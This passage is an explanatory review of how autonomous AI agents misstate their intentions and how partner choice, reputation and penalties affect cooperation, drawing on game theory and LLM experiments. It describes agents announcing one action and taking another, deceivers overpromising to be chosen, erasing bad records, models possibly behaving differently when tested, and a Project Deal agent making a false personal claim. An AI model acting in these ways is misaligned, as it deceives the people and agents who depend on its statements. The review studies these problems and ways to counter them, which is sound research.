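# Misreported Intentions and Partner Selection among Autonomous AI Agents

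## Stated intentions, partner choice and enforcement

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision. More and more of those tasks involve other agents. Suppose an agent needs a forty-page lease translated by noon. Four other agents offer to do it for the same price, and each says it will translate the whole document carefully and deliver on time. The hiring agent has never dealt with any of them, and it must either pick one or miss its deadline. One of the four plans to translate ten pages properly and pad out the rest, but its offer looks just like the others.

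When does an agent that misreports its intentions get hired, what does the agent that hires it lose, and when do agents keep cooperating anyway? Economists have studied these questions in people for decades. The research on AI agents is mostly recent and sometimes uses words like "lie" and "promise" loosely, so the terms need some care.

A stated intention is what an agent tells others it will do, before it acts. The agent misreports its intention if the statement differs from what it plans to do when it speaks. A broken announcement is any action that differs from the one announced, whether or not the agent planned this when it spoke. A deceiver is an agent that claims to be cooperative so that others will choose or trust it, and then does not cooperate.

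All four translation offers are cheap talk, the term Farrell and Rabin (1996) use in *Cheap Talk* for messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such messages can still be informative. In one of their examples, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know how able an applicant, Sally, is. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able either way and the company learns nothing. The translators all want the work regardless of what they intend to do with it, so the hiring agent learns nothing from their offers either.

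Partner selection is an agent's choice of whom to deal with, including the choice to deal with nobody or to leave. Studies differ in how much choice they allow. In the simulations of *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), each agent uses reputations to pick a partner for ten rounds, and that partner cannot refuse. The hiring agent in the lease example has more freedom because it can walk away.

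Enforcement means any arrangement that leaves an agent worse off for breaking a stated intention, or makes breaking it impossible, such as a penalty or a contract that a program carries out automatically. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment in much the same way, and call it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A penalty can therefore attract partners only if they know about it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also warn that the means of making promises credible can make threats credible too.

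The same report gives an everyday example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. This would help that user, but if every assistant did it, nobody could get a table.

### What an agent can misstate

A translator looking for work can mislead potential clients about what it will do, what it can do, or what it has done. Clients have different ways of checking each kind of claim.

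An agent's ability exists before the conversation starts, so the hiring agent can test it, for instance by asking for a sample page. An owner's listing for its own tool or agent consists mostly of claims about ability. A claim about which system is doing the work can also be tested in advance, and Hammond and colleagues point out that a deployer might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. The hiring agent can also check claims about the past ("two hundred leases, no complaints") if somebody kept records and the records belong to the same agent.

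There is much less evidence to check for a stated intention than for a stated ability. A perfect sample page proves that an agent has the skill, but not that it will take the same care with later pages. Farrell and Rabin also note that stating an intention can change the speaker's own incentives, whereas stating an ability does not. If Susan tells Roberto that she is going to a certain restaurant and he believes her, she now has a reason to go there, because that is where he will be.

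The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes a similar distinction between capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). It also lists trustworthiness and credibility separately. An agent may keep its commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and still have no way to convince a stranger that it will. An experiment in which agents exaggerate their skills is therefore weak evidence about whether they keep promises.

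### Why an action may differ from the announcement

At noon the hiring agent gets back ten good pages and thirty bad ones. The translator may have planned this when it made its offer, in which case the offer was a lie. It may have meant what it wrote but changed its mind at page ten, when a better-paid job came in. It may have misunderstood the order and thought that the thirty pages of annexes needed only a rough summary. Or it may have tried to translate everything but accidentally lost part of the file and not noticed.

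An agent that fails to do what it agreed to do may have lied about its plans, changed its mind or misread the order. Only the liar misreported its intention. The hiring agent loses as much in every case, but the remedies differ. A penalty gives a liar a reason to stop and may keep an agent from changing its mind, but it does little to prevent misreadings. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents that coordinate in natural language have to connect its words to actions in the same way. Agents from different makers may not, so they could misunderstand each other.

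*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that partly distinguishes these cases. Before each round of a game, every agent privately writes down what it plans to announce and what it plans to do. It then makes its announcement, sees everyone else's, and acts. The researchers call a deviation premeditated if the agent planned it and carried it out, and impulsive if the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed. The design also identifies agents that misreported their intentions, because they planned to deviate, but then acted as they had announced.

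An agent that misreports its intention is not always a deceiver, either. In one of the games, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Groups of five agents running Meta's model Llama-4-Maverick usually planned to order the cheap dish, announced the expensive one, and then ordered the cheap one. All five did better than they would have if everyone had ordered the expensive dish.

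The private plan is text that the model generated, and Shi and colleagues call it a self-report, not verified intent. The "impulsive" group can also include changes of mind, misunderstandings and slips, which the design cannot fully separate. Some of the misunderstandings may be about whether an announcement commits the agent, since some models in the same experiment treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk.

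*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, used a cruder measure. It assigned the models' announcements, so that every model would face the same opportunities to deviate, and counted any different action as a lie. A model that departs from an announcement somebody else chose for it has broken the announcement but has not misreported an intention, because it had not formed one. The scale for rating the models' written reasoning even has a level for phrases such as "changing mind" and "reconsidering", but those cases still counted as lies.

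### The trust game

A small game between a chooser and a partner captures much of the argument about promises between strangers. The partner may first say what it will do. The chooser then enters a deal or stays out. If the chooser enters, the partner either shares the proceeds or keeps everything.

| What happens | Chooser gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser stays out | 1 | 1 |
| The chooser enters and the partner shares | 3 | 3 |
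| The chooser enters and the partner keeps everything | 0 | 5 |

Suppose that the two will never meet again, that nobody else will hear what happened, and that each cares only about its own payoff. Once the chooser has entered, the partner keeps everything, because that brings it 5 rather than 3. Its earlier promise doesn't affect this choice, since breaking it carries no penalty. The chooser can predict this, so it stays out and gets 1 rather than entering and getting 0. Both end up with 1 when they could each have had 3.

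The partner still has an incentive to promise to share. If the promise persuades the chooser to enter, a partner that will share gets 3 instead of 1, and one that will keep everything gets 5 instead of 1. Both therefore say "I will share", and the deceiver stands to gain more.

Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, on a joint project. If both work hard, each gets 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan's promise to work hard is not credible, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and because she has no reason to keep her word even if he believes it. Farrell and Rabin call a promise "self-committing" when being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it, as in the restaurant example. The joint project is a full social dilemma because both colleagues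 are tempted to slack, whereas in the trust game only the partner is tempted, and the chooser must decide whether to believe the partner.

A chooser that believes a false promise earns 1 less than if it had stayed out and 3 less than it would with an honest partner. The pair still earns 5 in total, compared with 2 when the chooser stays out, so total earnings in a market can be high even when every chooser loses by taking part.

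The partner's calculation can change if the two will meet again, if other choosers hear what happened, or if a penalty reduces the payoff of 5 to below 3. People also do not always reason this way. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

### Why AI agents make the question practical

Unenforceable promises between strangers are an old problem that AI agents bring into routine software, partly because they can bargain in plain language. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no set negotiation protocol and without going back to their owners for approval. They could make offers in ordinary sentences, which can be false. One agent, discussing a day out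 with an employee's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online, in which case the statement was false but not a planned lie.

Agents are also easy to copy, rename and delete. Unlike a shopkeeper, who usually has to live with a bad reputation, the owner of an agent with a bad reputation can start another one with a clean record. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents will get little trust by default, because they can persuade and deceive and because a deployer can easily create or destroy them.

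Perrault and Wilder (2026) note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that people can copy, branch and fine-tune an agent, so it may have no single successor to inherit its reputation. If the agent doesn't particularly care how its successors fare, it has less reason to behave well now for the sake of future dealings. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, which reputation systems could then use. Without them, two agents may have no way of knowing that they have met before, in which case each meeting is effectively a one-shot game.

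Hammond and colleagues treat this as part of a more general worry. They list seven factors that can cause groups of AI agents to fail, including private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments. They also stress that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict where the users' interests diverge. In early 2025, they described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare.

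### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory can show which promises a rational listener should believe, given the payoffs and who knows what. But the payoffs are assumptions, and fixing them does not always determine the outcome. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating all talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, even when nobody has a reason to lie. They reject that outcome as absurd for people who share a language, but their rejection rests on a judgement about people rather than a proof.

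Evolutionary and learning models do not assume that agents reason. Agents copy what works or learn by trial and error, and the researcher watches which behaviour spreads. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), selfish learners that could choose their partners learned to cooperate with good ones and punish bad ones, while learners matched at random learned to always defect. This is good evidence that partner choice can sustain cooperation among simple learners under one set of rules. The result might differ under other rules, such as a right to refuse, and simple learners lack the habits that language models pick up from human writing.

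Experiments with people involve real promises, often with money at stake. It is doubtful how far the results apply to AI agents. Perrault and Wilder think it inappropriate to apply assumptions about human incentives to models, which cannot receive a cash payment and might not want one.

Researchers who work with language-model agents can record every message and rerun the same encounter with one thing changed, so their experiments provide the most direct evidence on how often agents fail to do what they announced, which claims win them partners, and which arrangements raise cooperation. They provide weaker evidence about motives. Perrault and Wilder show that a model giving up some of its own credits so that another model gains does not by itself establish concern for the other, since the first model may expect a favour in return. One test they propose is to vary whether the other model will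 learn of the decision. If the first model gives less when the other will not find out, the expected favour explains at least part of its generosity.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is sceptical that such results hold outside the experiment. The games are very simple, and the famous ones probably appear in the training data. Irrelevant changes of wording can shift the results, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Foundation also says that current models are not very strategic, but this criticism rests on work from 2024 and is likely to become outdated first. The criticism about wording has held up better. Perrault and Wilder, working with the frontier models of 2026, still report that changing the framing or the suggested role can alter behaviour dramatically.

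Researchers can learn what agents do outside arranged tests only by observing systems in use. They rarely see an agent's private plans or know what would have happened under other conditions, and they often have to rely on somebody noticing that a deal went wrong. Project Deal, a pilot market with volunteers and no particular incentive to cheat, gives reason to doubt that people will notice. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, which on average sold the same item for $2.68 less. Participants still rated the fairness of the weaker model's deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for the stronger model's. If people overlook a price gap of that size, they will probably overlook some broken promises too, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that agents keep their promises.

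## What game theory predicts when promises cannot be enforced

Any partner in the trust game would promise to share, so the chooser learns nothing from a stranger's promise. Some other statements are just as easy to make and no more binding, yet a sensible listener can believe them because the speaker would not want to make them if they were false.

### When cheap talk is informative

In Farrell and Rabin's example, the job applicant Sally told the company the truth if she wanted the job that suited her, and otherwise told it nothing useful. Often people have reason to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled such cases in 1982, and Farrell and Rabin retell the model with Sally. Her ability can now lie anywhere on a scale, and the company sets her pay and workload by how able it thinks she is. She would like it to overrate her a little, so that it pays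 her more, but not so much that it gives her work she can't handle.

The company gains nothing by marking down Sally's claims, because if it takes ten points off whatever she says, she adds ten more. But vaguer statements can still be informative. Suppose every ability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and Sally wants the company to think hers is 0.1 higher than it is. Suppose also that the company takes anything she says to mean either "low" or "high". Applicants below 0.3 say "low", and the company estimates their ability at 0.15, the group's average. The rest say "high", and the company estimates theirs at 0.65. An applicant at 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3. Saying "low" gets her 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 she would get by saying "high", so she tells the truth.

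The cut-off is 0.3 because an applicant there would like to pass for 0.4, which is halfway between the two ratings, so she doesn't mind which one she gets. If applicants want to exaggerate more, the cut-off falls. Once they want to add 0.25 or more, everybody says "high" and the company learns nothing.

Online sellers provide a real example of informative talk. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) compared asking prices across millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. The researchers argue that some sellers choose a round number to signal that they will accept less to sell faster. A patient seller has no reason to copy them, because the signal would bring lower offers.

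Talk can also help agents avoid choosing actions that conflict. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talking helped them coordinate on which one would enter, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

### Why "I will share" is not credible

Farrell and Rabin ask whether a message is self-committing, meaning that being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. They also ask whether it is self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. Susan's restaurant announcement passes both tests, since she gains nothing by sending Roberto to a place where she won't be.

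The promise "I will share" fails both tests of credibility in the one-shot trust game. Even if the chooser believes it, the partner gets 5 by keeping everything and only 3 by sharing, so it has a reason to break the promise. A partner that plans to keep everything also wants to be believed even more than an honest partner does, because it gains more from being chosen.

A message can also pass one test and fail the other. In an example Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann's 1990 work, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, hunting stag is her best choice, so the message is self-committing. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt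 stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7.

Aumann concluded that Calliope should not believe the message. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal. The talk would have to be quite persuasive, because with these payoffs Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will too.

The chooser in the trust game may have reason to enter that doesn't depend on the promise. Perhaps some partners share even when it lowers their own payoff, because their designers built them that way. If q is the fraction of partners who do this, the chooser should still put the chance of sharing at q after hearing the promise, since all partners promise to share. Entering yields 3q on average and staying out yields 1, so the chooser should enter when 3q ≥ 1, that is, when at least a third of partners would share.

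### Choosing the highest of five promises

This rule assumes that the chooser meets one partner at random. If the chooser can compare several partners and picks one based on their promises, it can do much worse.

Suppose a chooser has five candidates, each with an independent 20% chance of being a deceiver. The chooser gets 3 from an honest partner, 0 from a deceiver and 1 from staying out. Honest candidates promise what they will deliver, deceivers promise slightly more, and the chooser takes the highest promise. The chooser therefore gets an honest partner only if all five candidates are honest, which happens about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Its expected payoff is 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98, which is slightly less than it would get by staying out and much less than the 2.4 it could expect from picking a candidate at random.

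A longer list of candidates makes this worse. The chooser expects a payoff of 1.92 with two candidates, 1.23 with four and 0.32 with ten. With five, the expected payoff is very close to that of staying out, and their order would reverse if each candidate had a 19% chance of being a deceiver. The loss compared with a random pick is much larger, and such small changes would not remove it.

In the example, every honest candidate is worth 3 to the chooser, so a higher promise never indicates a better partner. If some honest candidates were much better than others and promised more because of it, choosing the highest promise would sometimes lead to a better partner. The example also assumes that deceivers know what honest candidates promise and can always promise slightly more.

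The calculation also assumes that each candidate's honesty is independent of the others'. This may be wrong for AI agents, which are easy to copy. If the five candidates were copies of one program, they would all be honest or all be deceivers. The chooser would then expect 2.4 whichever candidate it chose, so comparing promises would do no harm.

If the chooser discounts high promises by subtracting the same amount from every promise, the deceiver still ranks highest. If it treats every promise above the honest level as equal to that level, the candidates tie, so it picks at random and gets 2.4. It could also choose the lowest promise. As long as deceivers keep overpromising, it then ends up with a deceiver only if all five candidates are deceivers, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. But deceivers that notice this can promise slightly less than honest candidates do and again win 67% of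 the time.

A chooser that ignores the promises and picks at random averages 2.4, whatever the deceivers say. If deceivers promise exactly what honest candidates promise, no rule can do better.

### When repeated dealings make sharing pay

A partner that expects further deals has something to lose by cheating. Let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on the next round's payoff. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. δ is lower if the partner is impatient or if there may not be a next round.

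Suppose that choosers keep entering as long as a partner has always shared, and that nobody enters with a known deceiver again. The partner can then choose between these two streams of payoffs:

Share every time: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Keep everything once: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good for the partner as not sharing when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the 2 that the partner gains now by not sharing equals the discounted sum of the 2 it loses in every later round.

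This calculation assumes that every deception becomes known. If only half do, sharing is the better choice when δ is at least 2/3, and if only one in ten does, δ must be at least about 0.91. An agent that knows it is on its last job has a δ of zero, so it will keep everything.

Repetition makes the promise self-committing for a patient partner, because the chooser will keep coming back if it believes the promise. The promise is still not self-signalling, because an impatient partner, or one about to leave the market, gains by making the same promise and breaking it. Farrell and Rabin find the same problem with two firms considering collusion. Both may find it worth following the plan "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", but a firm that intends to cheat would also like its rival to accept.

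They add in a footnote that such a proposal could become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if it had never cooperated. In the trust game, a penalty above 2 makes sharing the better choice. But some partners may know that they won't deliver whatever the penalty, perhaps because they can't do the work. Only a penalty above 4 deters them, because they then do better if the chooser stays out.

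### Coming back under a new name

A bad reputation does not deter a partner that can easily drop it. Suppose a known deceiver can return under a new name, choosers treat it like any other newcomer, and returning reduces its payoff by F. A partner that keeps everything gains 2 now, loses F in the next round, and then carries on as before. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if F ≥ 2/δ. With δ at 0.9, F must be at least 2.22. If F is zero, the partner will not share, however patient it is. The earlier condition, δ ≥ 1/2, still applies, because a partner can also deceive once and keep its bad name.

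An entry fee is one way to impose this cost, but honest newcomers have to pay it too. An honest agent that stays in the market indefinitely gains 2 per round over not taking part. This is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, so the agent will pay any fee up to that amount. Whenever δ ≥ 1/2, some fee is high enough to deter deceivers and low enough for this agent to accept. An honest agent that wants only one job gains just 2, so it would stay out.

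Choosers could also make newcomers wait for work. Waiting one round never deters a deceiver, but waiting two rounds does if δ is at least 0.62. An owner could get around this rule by registering spare names early, whereas a fee would apply to every name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large community in which both sides are tempted to defect. Players meet at random, and each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them, so 1 − α plays the same role as δ. If players cannot change their names and everyone can see their past actions, full cooperation is possible when α ≤ 1/2, the same threshold as in the trust game.

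Even if players can change names freely, they can in principle sustain full cooperation by threatening that everyone will defect if anyone defects once. But a single mistake, or one troublemaker, would then end cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick describe a sturdier arrangement, in which established players with good records sometimes defect on newcomers, who cooperate anyway. These losses act as dues, which a player who changes names must bear again. The two also report that when people trade cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation sends a card first and risks getting nothing back.

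With dues, the average payoff per round is about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that when α is below 0.3, no other arrangement can do noticeably better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. Dues create this gap by letting established players take something from newcomers. This loses the least value because part of what the newcomer loses goes to somebody else. More value would be lost if newcomers merely started with small deals.

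Cooperation can therefore survive even when players can easily change their names, but honest newcomers are worse off because others can cheat and return under new names. An entry fee avoids this problem only if players are fairly similar. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, so they can expect to earn at most about 10, and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee would have to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 that a rich player gains by defecting, and no poor player would pay that much to earn about 10.

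"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors permanent pseudonyms. An intermediary checks who each player is and certifies one pseudonym per player for each community. It can do this without seeing the pseudonym by using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Players may still use uncertified names, but others will defect against them if they do. This restores full cooperation without a fee. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to limit certificates by owner rather than by agent, because an owner can create as many agents as it likes.

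### When partners see only part of the record

Agents often have incomplete information about a partner's past conduct. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population in which agents meet at random and see a random sample of their partner's past actions. A few agents follow fixed rules, whether or not the rules benefit them. Including these agents undermines some earlier explanations of cooperation, such as one in which agents cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect on everyone. If even one agent always defects, the others must assume that defection has already begun to spread.

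The temptation to defect depends on two numbers, g and l. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. Defecting therefore gains an agent g when the other cooperates and saves it l when the other defects.

If g is greater than l, cooperation fails no matter how many past actions agents can see. Defecting then gains an agent the most against partners with clean records, because they are likely to cooperate. Agents therefore have no reason to treat a partner with a clean record better than one with a bad record, so an agent that always defects does best.

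If g is smaller than l, agents can sustain cooperation by looking at only two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two. If they see one, some agents punish it and others let it pass. If all agents let it pass, an agent could defect occasionally with little risk that a partner would see two defections. If all agents punished it, each defection would provoke about two more, and cooperation would collapse. In an example where g is 1 and l is 3, one agent in six punishes a single defection.

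Farrell and Rabin's joint project is on the boundary between these cases, because a colleague who slacks gains 1 whatever the other does. Cooperation is possible there, but it is not stable if a small group of agents switches to another strategy together.

Heller and Mohlin also varied what the sample shows:

| What an agent sees of its partner's past deals | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
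| The partner's action in one deal | g < l and g < 1 |
| The partner's actions in two or more deals | g < l |
| Whether both sides cooperated in each of two or more deals, but not who was at fault if they didn't | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Both sides' actions in two or more deals | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's actions in two or more deals, but only where the other side cooperated | For any g and l in the model |

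A record can work better when it omits deals in which the other side defected. If it includes them, an agent that punishes a deceiver may look like a deceiver itself, but if it leaves them out, agents can punish without harming their own reputation. A list of complaints that doesn't establish who was at fault is closer to the third row. It can support cooperation only if the gain from cheating is less than half of what the victim loses.

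These conditions make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If everyone defects, no agent gains by being the only one to cooperate, so universal defection can persist under any of these records. Heller and Mohlin added a round of talk, which very slightly lowers the speaker's payoff, to the cases where agents see only their partner's actions. When g is less than l and agents see at least two past actions, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome. When g is greater than l, no outcome is stable, and the population occasionally switches between cooperation and defection. Unenforceable statements can therefore help agents reach cooperation if their records already support it.

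### When agents can hide part of the record

Sellers sometimes bribe or harass customers into removing bad reviews. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied what happens to cooperation when agents can do this routinely. After each deal, an agent sees the entry its action would add to its record and can erase it, but it cannot invent good entries. Its next partner sees the entries that remain, but not how many deals the agent has made or when.

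This removes the threat of punishment. Whatever an agent does, it can keep the record it already has, so its prospects never get worse on average. It will cooperate only if a new good entry would improve its prospects, and there is a limit to how much they can improve. Once a better record would barely help, the agent defects and erases the evidence.

Pei derives a limit on how much such agents cooperate. With the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's community, an agent that expects to be active for 1,000 rounds, and puts a weight of 0.9 on the next round if it survives until then, will on average cooperate in at most about 27 of them. In models of repeated games, agents that stay longer usually cooperate more because they have more to lose. In Pei's model, they cooperate less if they stay long enough, because most of them have already built up a good record and stopped cooperating.

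Agents with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to care about. At intermediate lifespans, some cooperation can survive if g is greater than l. New agents cooperate with established agents, those that have already built a record, and established agents defect on everyone. This works only while established agents are few enough that a new agent can expect to benefit once it is established.

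Pei finds that if g is less than or equal to l, no cooperation survives small private differences in what the agents want. This reverses Heller and Mohlin's result, in which cooperation required g to be no greater than l. Cooperation also fails between buyers and sellers. If sellers can erase reviews, and buyers' own records don't depend on what sellers do, sellers never supply good products in any equilibrium that survives such differences. These sellers are in much the same position as the partner in the trust game, so editable records look like a poor basis for trusting strangers.

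Deleting entries from a record also damages cooperation more than abandoning the record. In Friedman and Resnick's community, a player who takes a new name loses its good entries along with the bad ones, and that loss keeps most players honest. An agent that can delete single entries avoids the loss by removing only the bad ones. Pei shows that the rate of cooperation then stays below a fixed limit short of 100%, even if only one side of the market can delete entries and however patient or long-lived the agents are.

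These results depend on deletions leaving no trace. If a record also shows how many deals went unreviewed, or the date of each review, partners can count a gap against the agent. Pei suggests that platforms could show only the average rating from the past six months, because good entries then expire and the agent has to earn new ones. Showing only the latest ten reviews, for example, would not help, because the agent could keep the same ten on display indefinitely by deleting every later one.

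## Evolutionary and learning models of deceivers among cooperators

Each agent in an evolutionary model follows a fixed strategy, such as "promise to share, then keep everything", whereas the partner in the trust game works out which choice earns the most. Strategies that earn more become more common. This may happen because successful animals have more offspring, because people copy neighbours who do well, or because owners replace low-earning programs with ones that earn more.

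Many of these models use the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Suppose choosers enter with every partner, 90% of partners are honest and earn 3 by sharing, and the other 10% are deceivers who keep everything and earn 5. The average is 3.2, so the deceivers' share grows at a rate of 1.8 and the honest partners' share shrinks at a rate of 0.2. Payoffs change as the mix changes, for instance because choosers who keep losing stop entering. The population may settle at an equilibrium or cycle forever.

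### Paying to recognise cooperators

People who blush when they lie will sometimes embarrass themselves, but anyone who knows about the blush has reason to trust them when they don't blush. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses this idea to explain how a conscience could benefit its owner. A conscience commits its owner to actions that will later look unattractive, such as sharing the proceeds once the chooser has entered.

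A conscience attracts partners only if they can recognise it, and checking for it takes effort. Suppose a chooser in the trust game can give up 0.1 of its payoff to find out whether a partner will share. If a fraction q of partners are honest, a chooser that checks gets 3 by entering with an honest partner and 1 by staying out when it finds a deceiver, so it averages 0.9 + 2q after subtracting the 0.1. Entering without checking yields an average of 3q. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 0.9.

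If more than 90% of partners are honest, choosers stop checking, so deceivers earn 5 to the honest partners' 3 and become more common. If fewer than 90% are honest, choosers check, deceivers earn only 1, and honest partners become more common. The population settles at 90% honest partners and 10% deceivers. With these payoffs, the deceivers' share equals the payoff a chooser gives up to make a check, so reducing that amount reduces the share of deceivers. Honest partners must also make up at least 5% of the population to become established, because below that share choosers do better to stay out than to check anyone.

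The mix of cooperators and deceivers depends on two assumptions. The first is that checks reveal the truth, so an imitator cannot learn to control its blushing. The second is that choosers start checking again as soon as deceivers become common.

Sobkowicz (2018), in *Simulations of assortative matching*, dropped the second assumption. His 1,000 agents inherit their ability to recognise others, and a better ability takes more from their payoff. Cooperators also give up some payoff to make their character visible, as defectors do to hide theirs, and any agent can refuse a match. In one run, cooperators and defectors settled into a fairly stable mix. When Sobkowicz raised the deduction for recognition by half, cooperators took over almost completely for long periods. With so few defectors to detect, cooperators that invested less in recognition earned more and spread. Well-hidden defectors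 invaded several times, and each time the cooperators that could still recognise them recovered. Around the 1,450th iteration, too few of these cooperators were left, so defectors took over the whole population within 14 iterations and cooperation never recovered.

The timing of the collapse varied with the random numbers Sobkowicz used, but the cause was the same. A population that has had no deceivers for a while tends to lose its defences against them.

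### The secret handshake

In 1990, Arthur Robson proposed a way for a few cooperators to get started among defectors. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, call it the secret handshake effect. A few newcomers send a signal that the rest of the population doesn't see or has no use for. They cooperate with agents that send the same signal, and treat everyone else as everyone else treats them.

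In Farrell and Rabin's joint project, two slackers get 6 each and two hard workers get 7 each. Suppose newcomers enter a population of slackers, send a signal, and work hard only with agents that also send it. They earn 6 with the slackers and 7 with each other, so they spread. At this stage the signal is perfectly reliable, because only agents that work hard with each other send it. But an agent that copies the signal and then slacks gets 8 from each newcomer it meets, while the newcomer gets only 5, so copiers spread even faster. Once copiers make up more than half of the agents sending the signal, newcomers earn less than slackers that never signal.

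The handshake lasts longer if copying it brings no advantage. In the stag hunt from the previous section, two stag hunters get 9 each, and an agent that hunts rabbits while its partner hunts stag gets 8. A copier that sends the signal and then hunts rabbits does worse than the agents it copies, as long as copiers make up fewer than one in eight of the agents that signal. This is the same threshold as before, where a rational agent hunts stag only if it is at least 87.5% certain that its partner will too.

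A handshake also needs an unused signal. Heller and Mohlin note that newcomers cannot recognise each other if the population already uses every available message. This limits handshakes in models with two or three messages, but agents that write in ordinary language can always invent another phrase.

### When the ability to deceive evolves

In Heller and Mohlin's model, preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from its payoffs (it might like cooperating for its own sake), and a level of sophistication, with higher levels reducing its payoff more. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other agent's preferences and can make that agent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if the two agents have the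 same level, both see each other's preferences correctly and play an equilibrium based on them.

Heller and Mohlin show that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if agents always choose the actions with the highest total payoff. The reasoning resembles that of the secret handshake. If agents of one type did badly with each other, a variant that cooperated with copies of itself but treated everyone else the same way would spread.

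This does not guarantee cooperation, because efficient behaviour may be unstable too. It lasts only if the gain from deviating is smaller than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it deceives the simplest agents. If several levels of sophistication are possible, the effective cost is the lowest of these ratios. In the joint project, an agent gains 1 by slacking while its colleague works hard. Suppose extra sophistication costs 0.3 and deceives simple agents half the time. The effective cost is then 0.6, so deceivers spread, because their average gain of 0.5 exceeds the 0.3 cost. If they succeed only a fifth of the time, the effective cost is 1.5 and cooperation lasts. When the effective cost is too low for cooperation to last, mutual slacking isn't stable either, so the population never settles.

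The efficiency result holds even if agents lose almost nothing by deceiving less sophisticated ones, but it requires equally sophisticated agents to read each other's preferences correctly. Agents that have only each other's messages as evidence cannot do this, so the result gives little reason to expect efficiency among them.

### Cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit

Lying benefits an agent only when its partners cooperate selectively, since agents that always defect leave a deceiver nothing to gain and agents that always cooperate can be exploited without deception. McNally and Jackson (2013) therefore argue, in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, that the rules that protect cooperation also favour deceivers.

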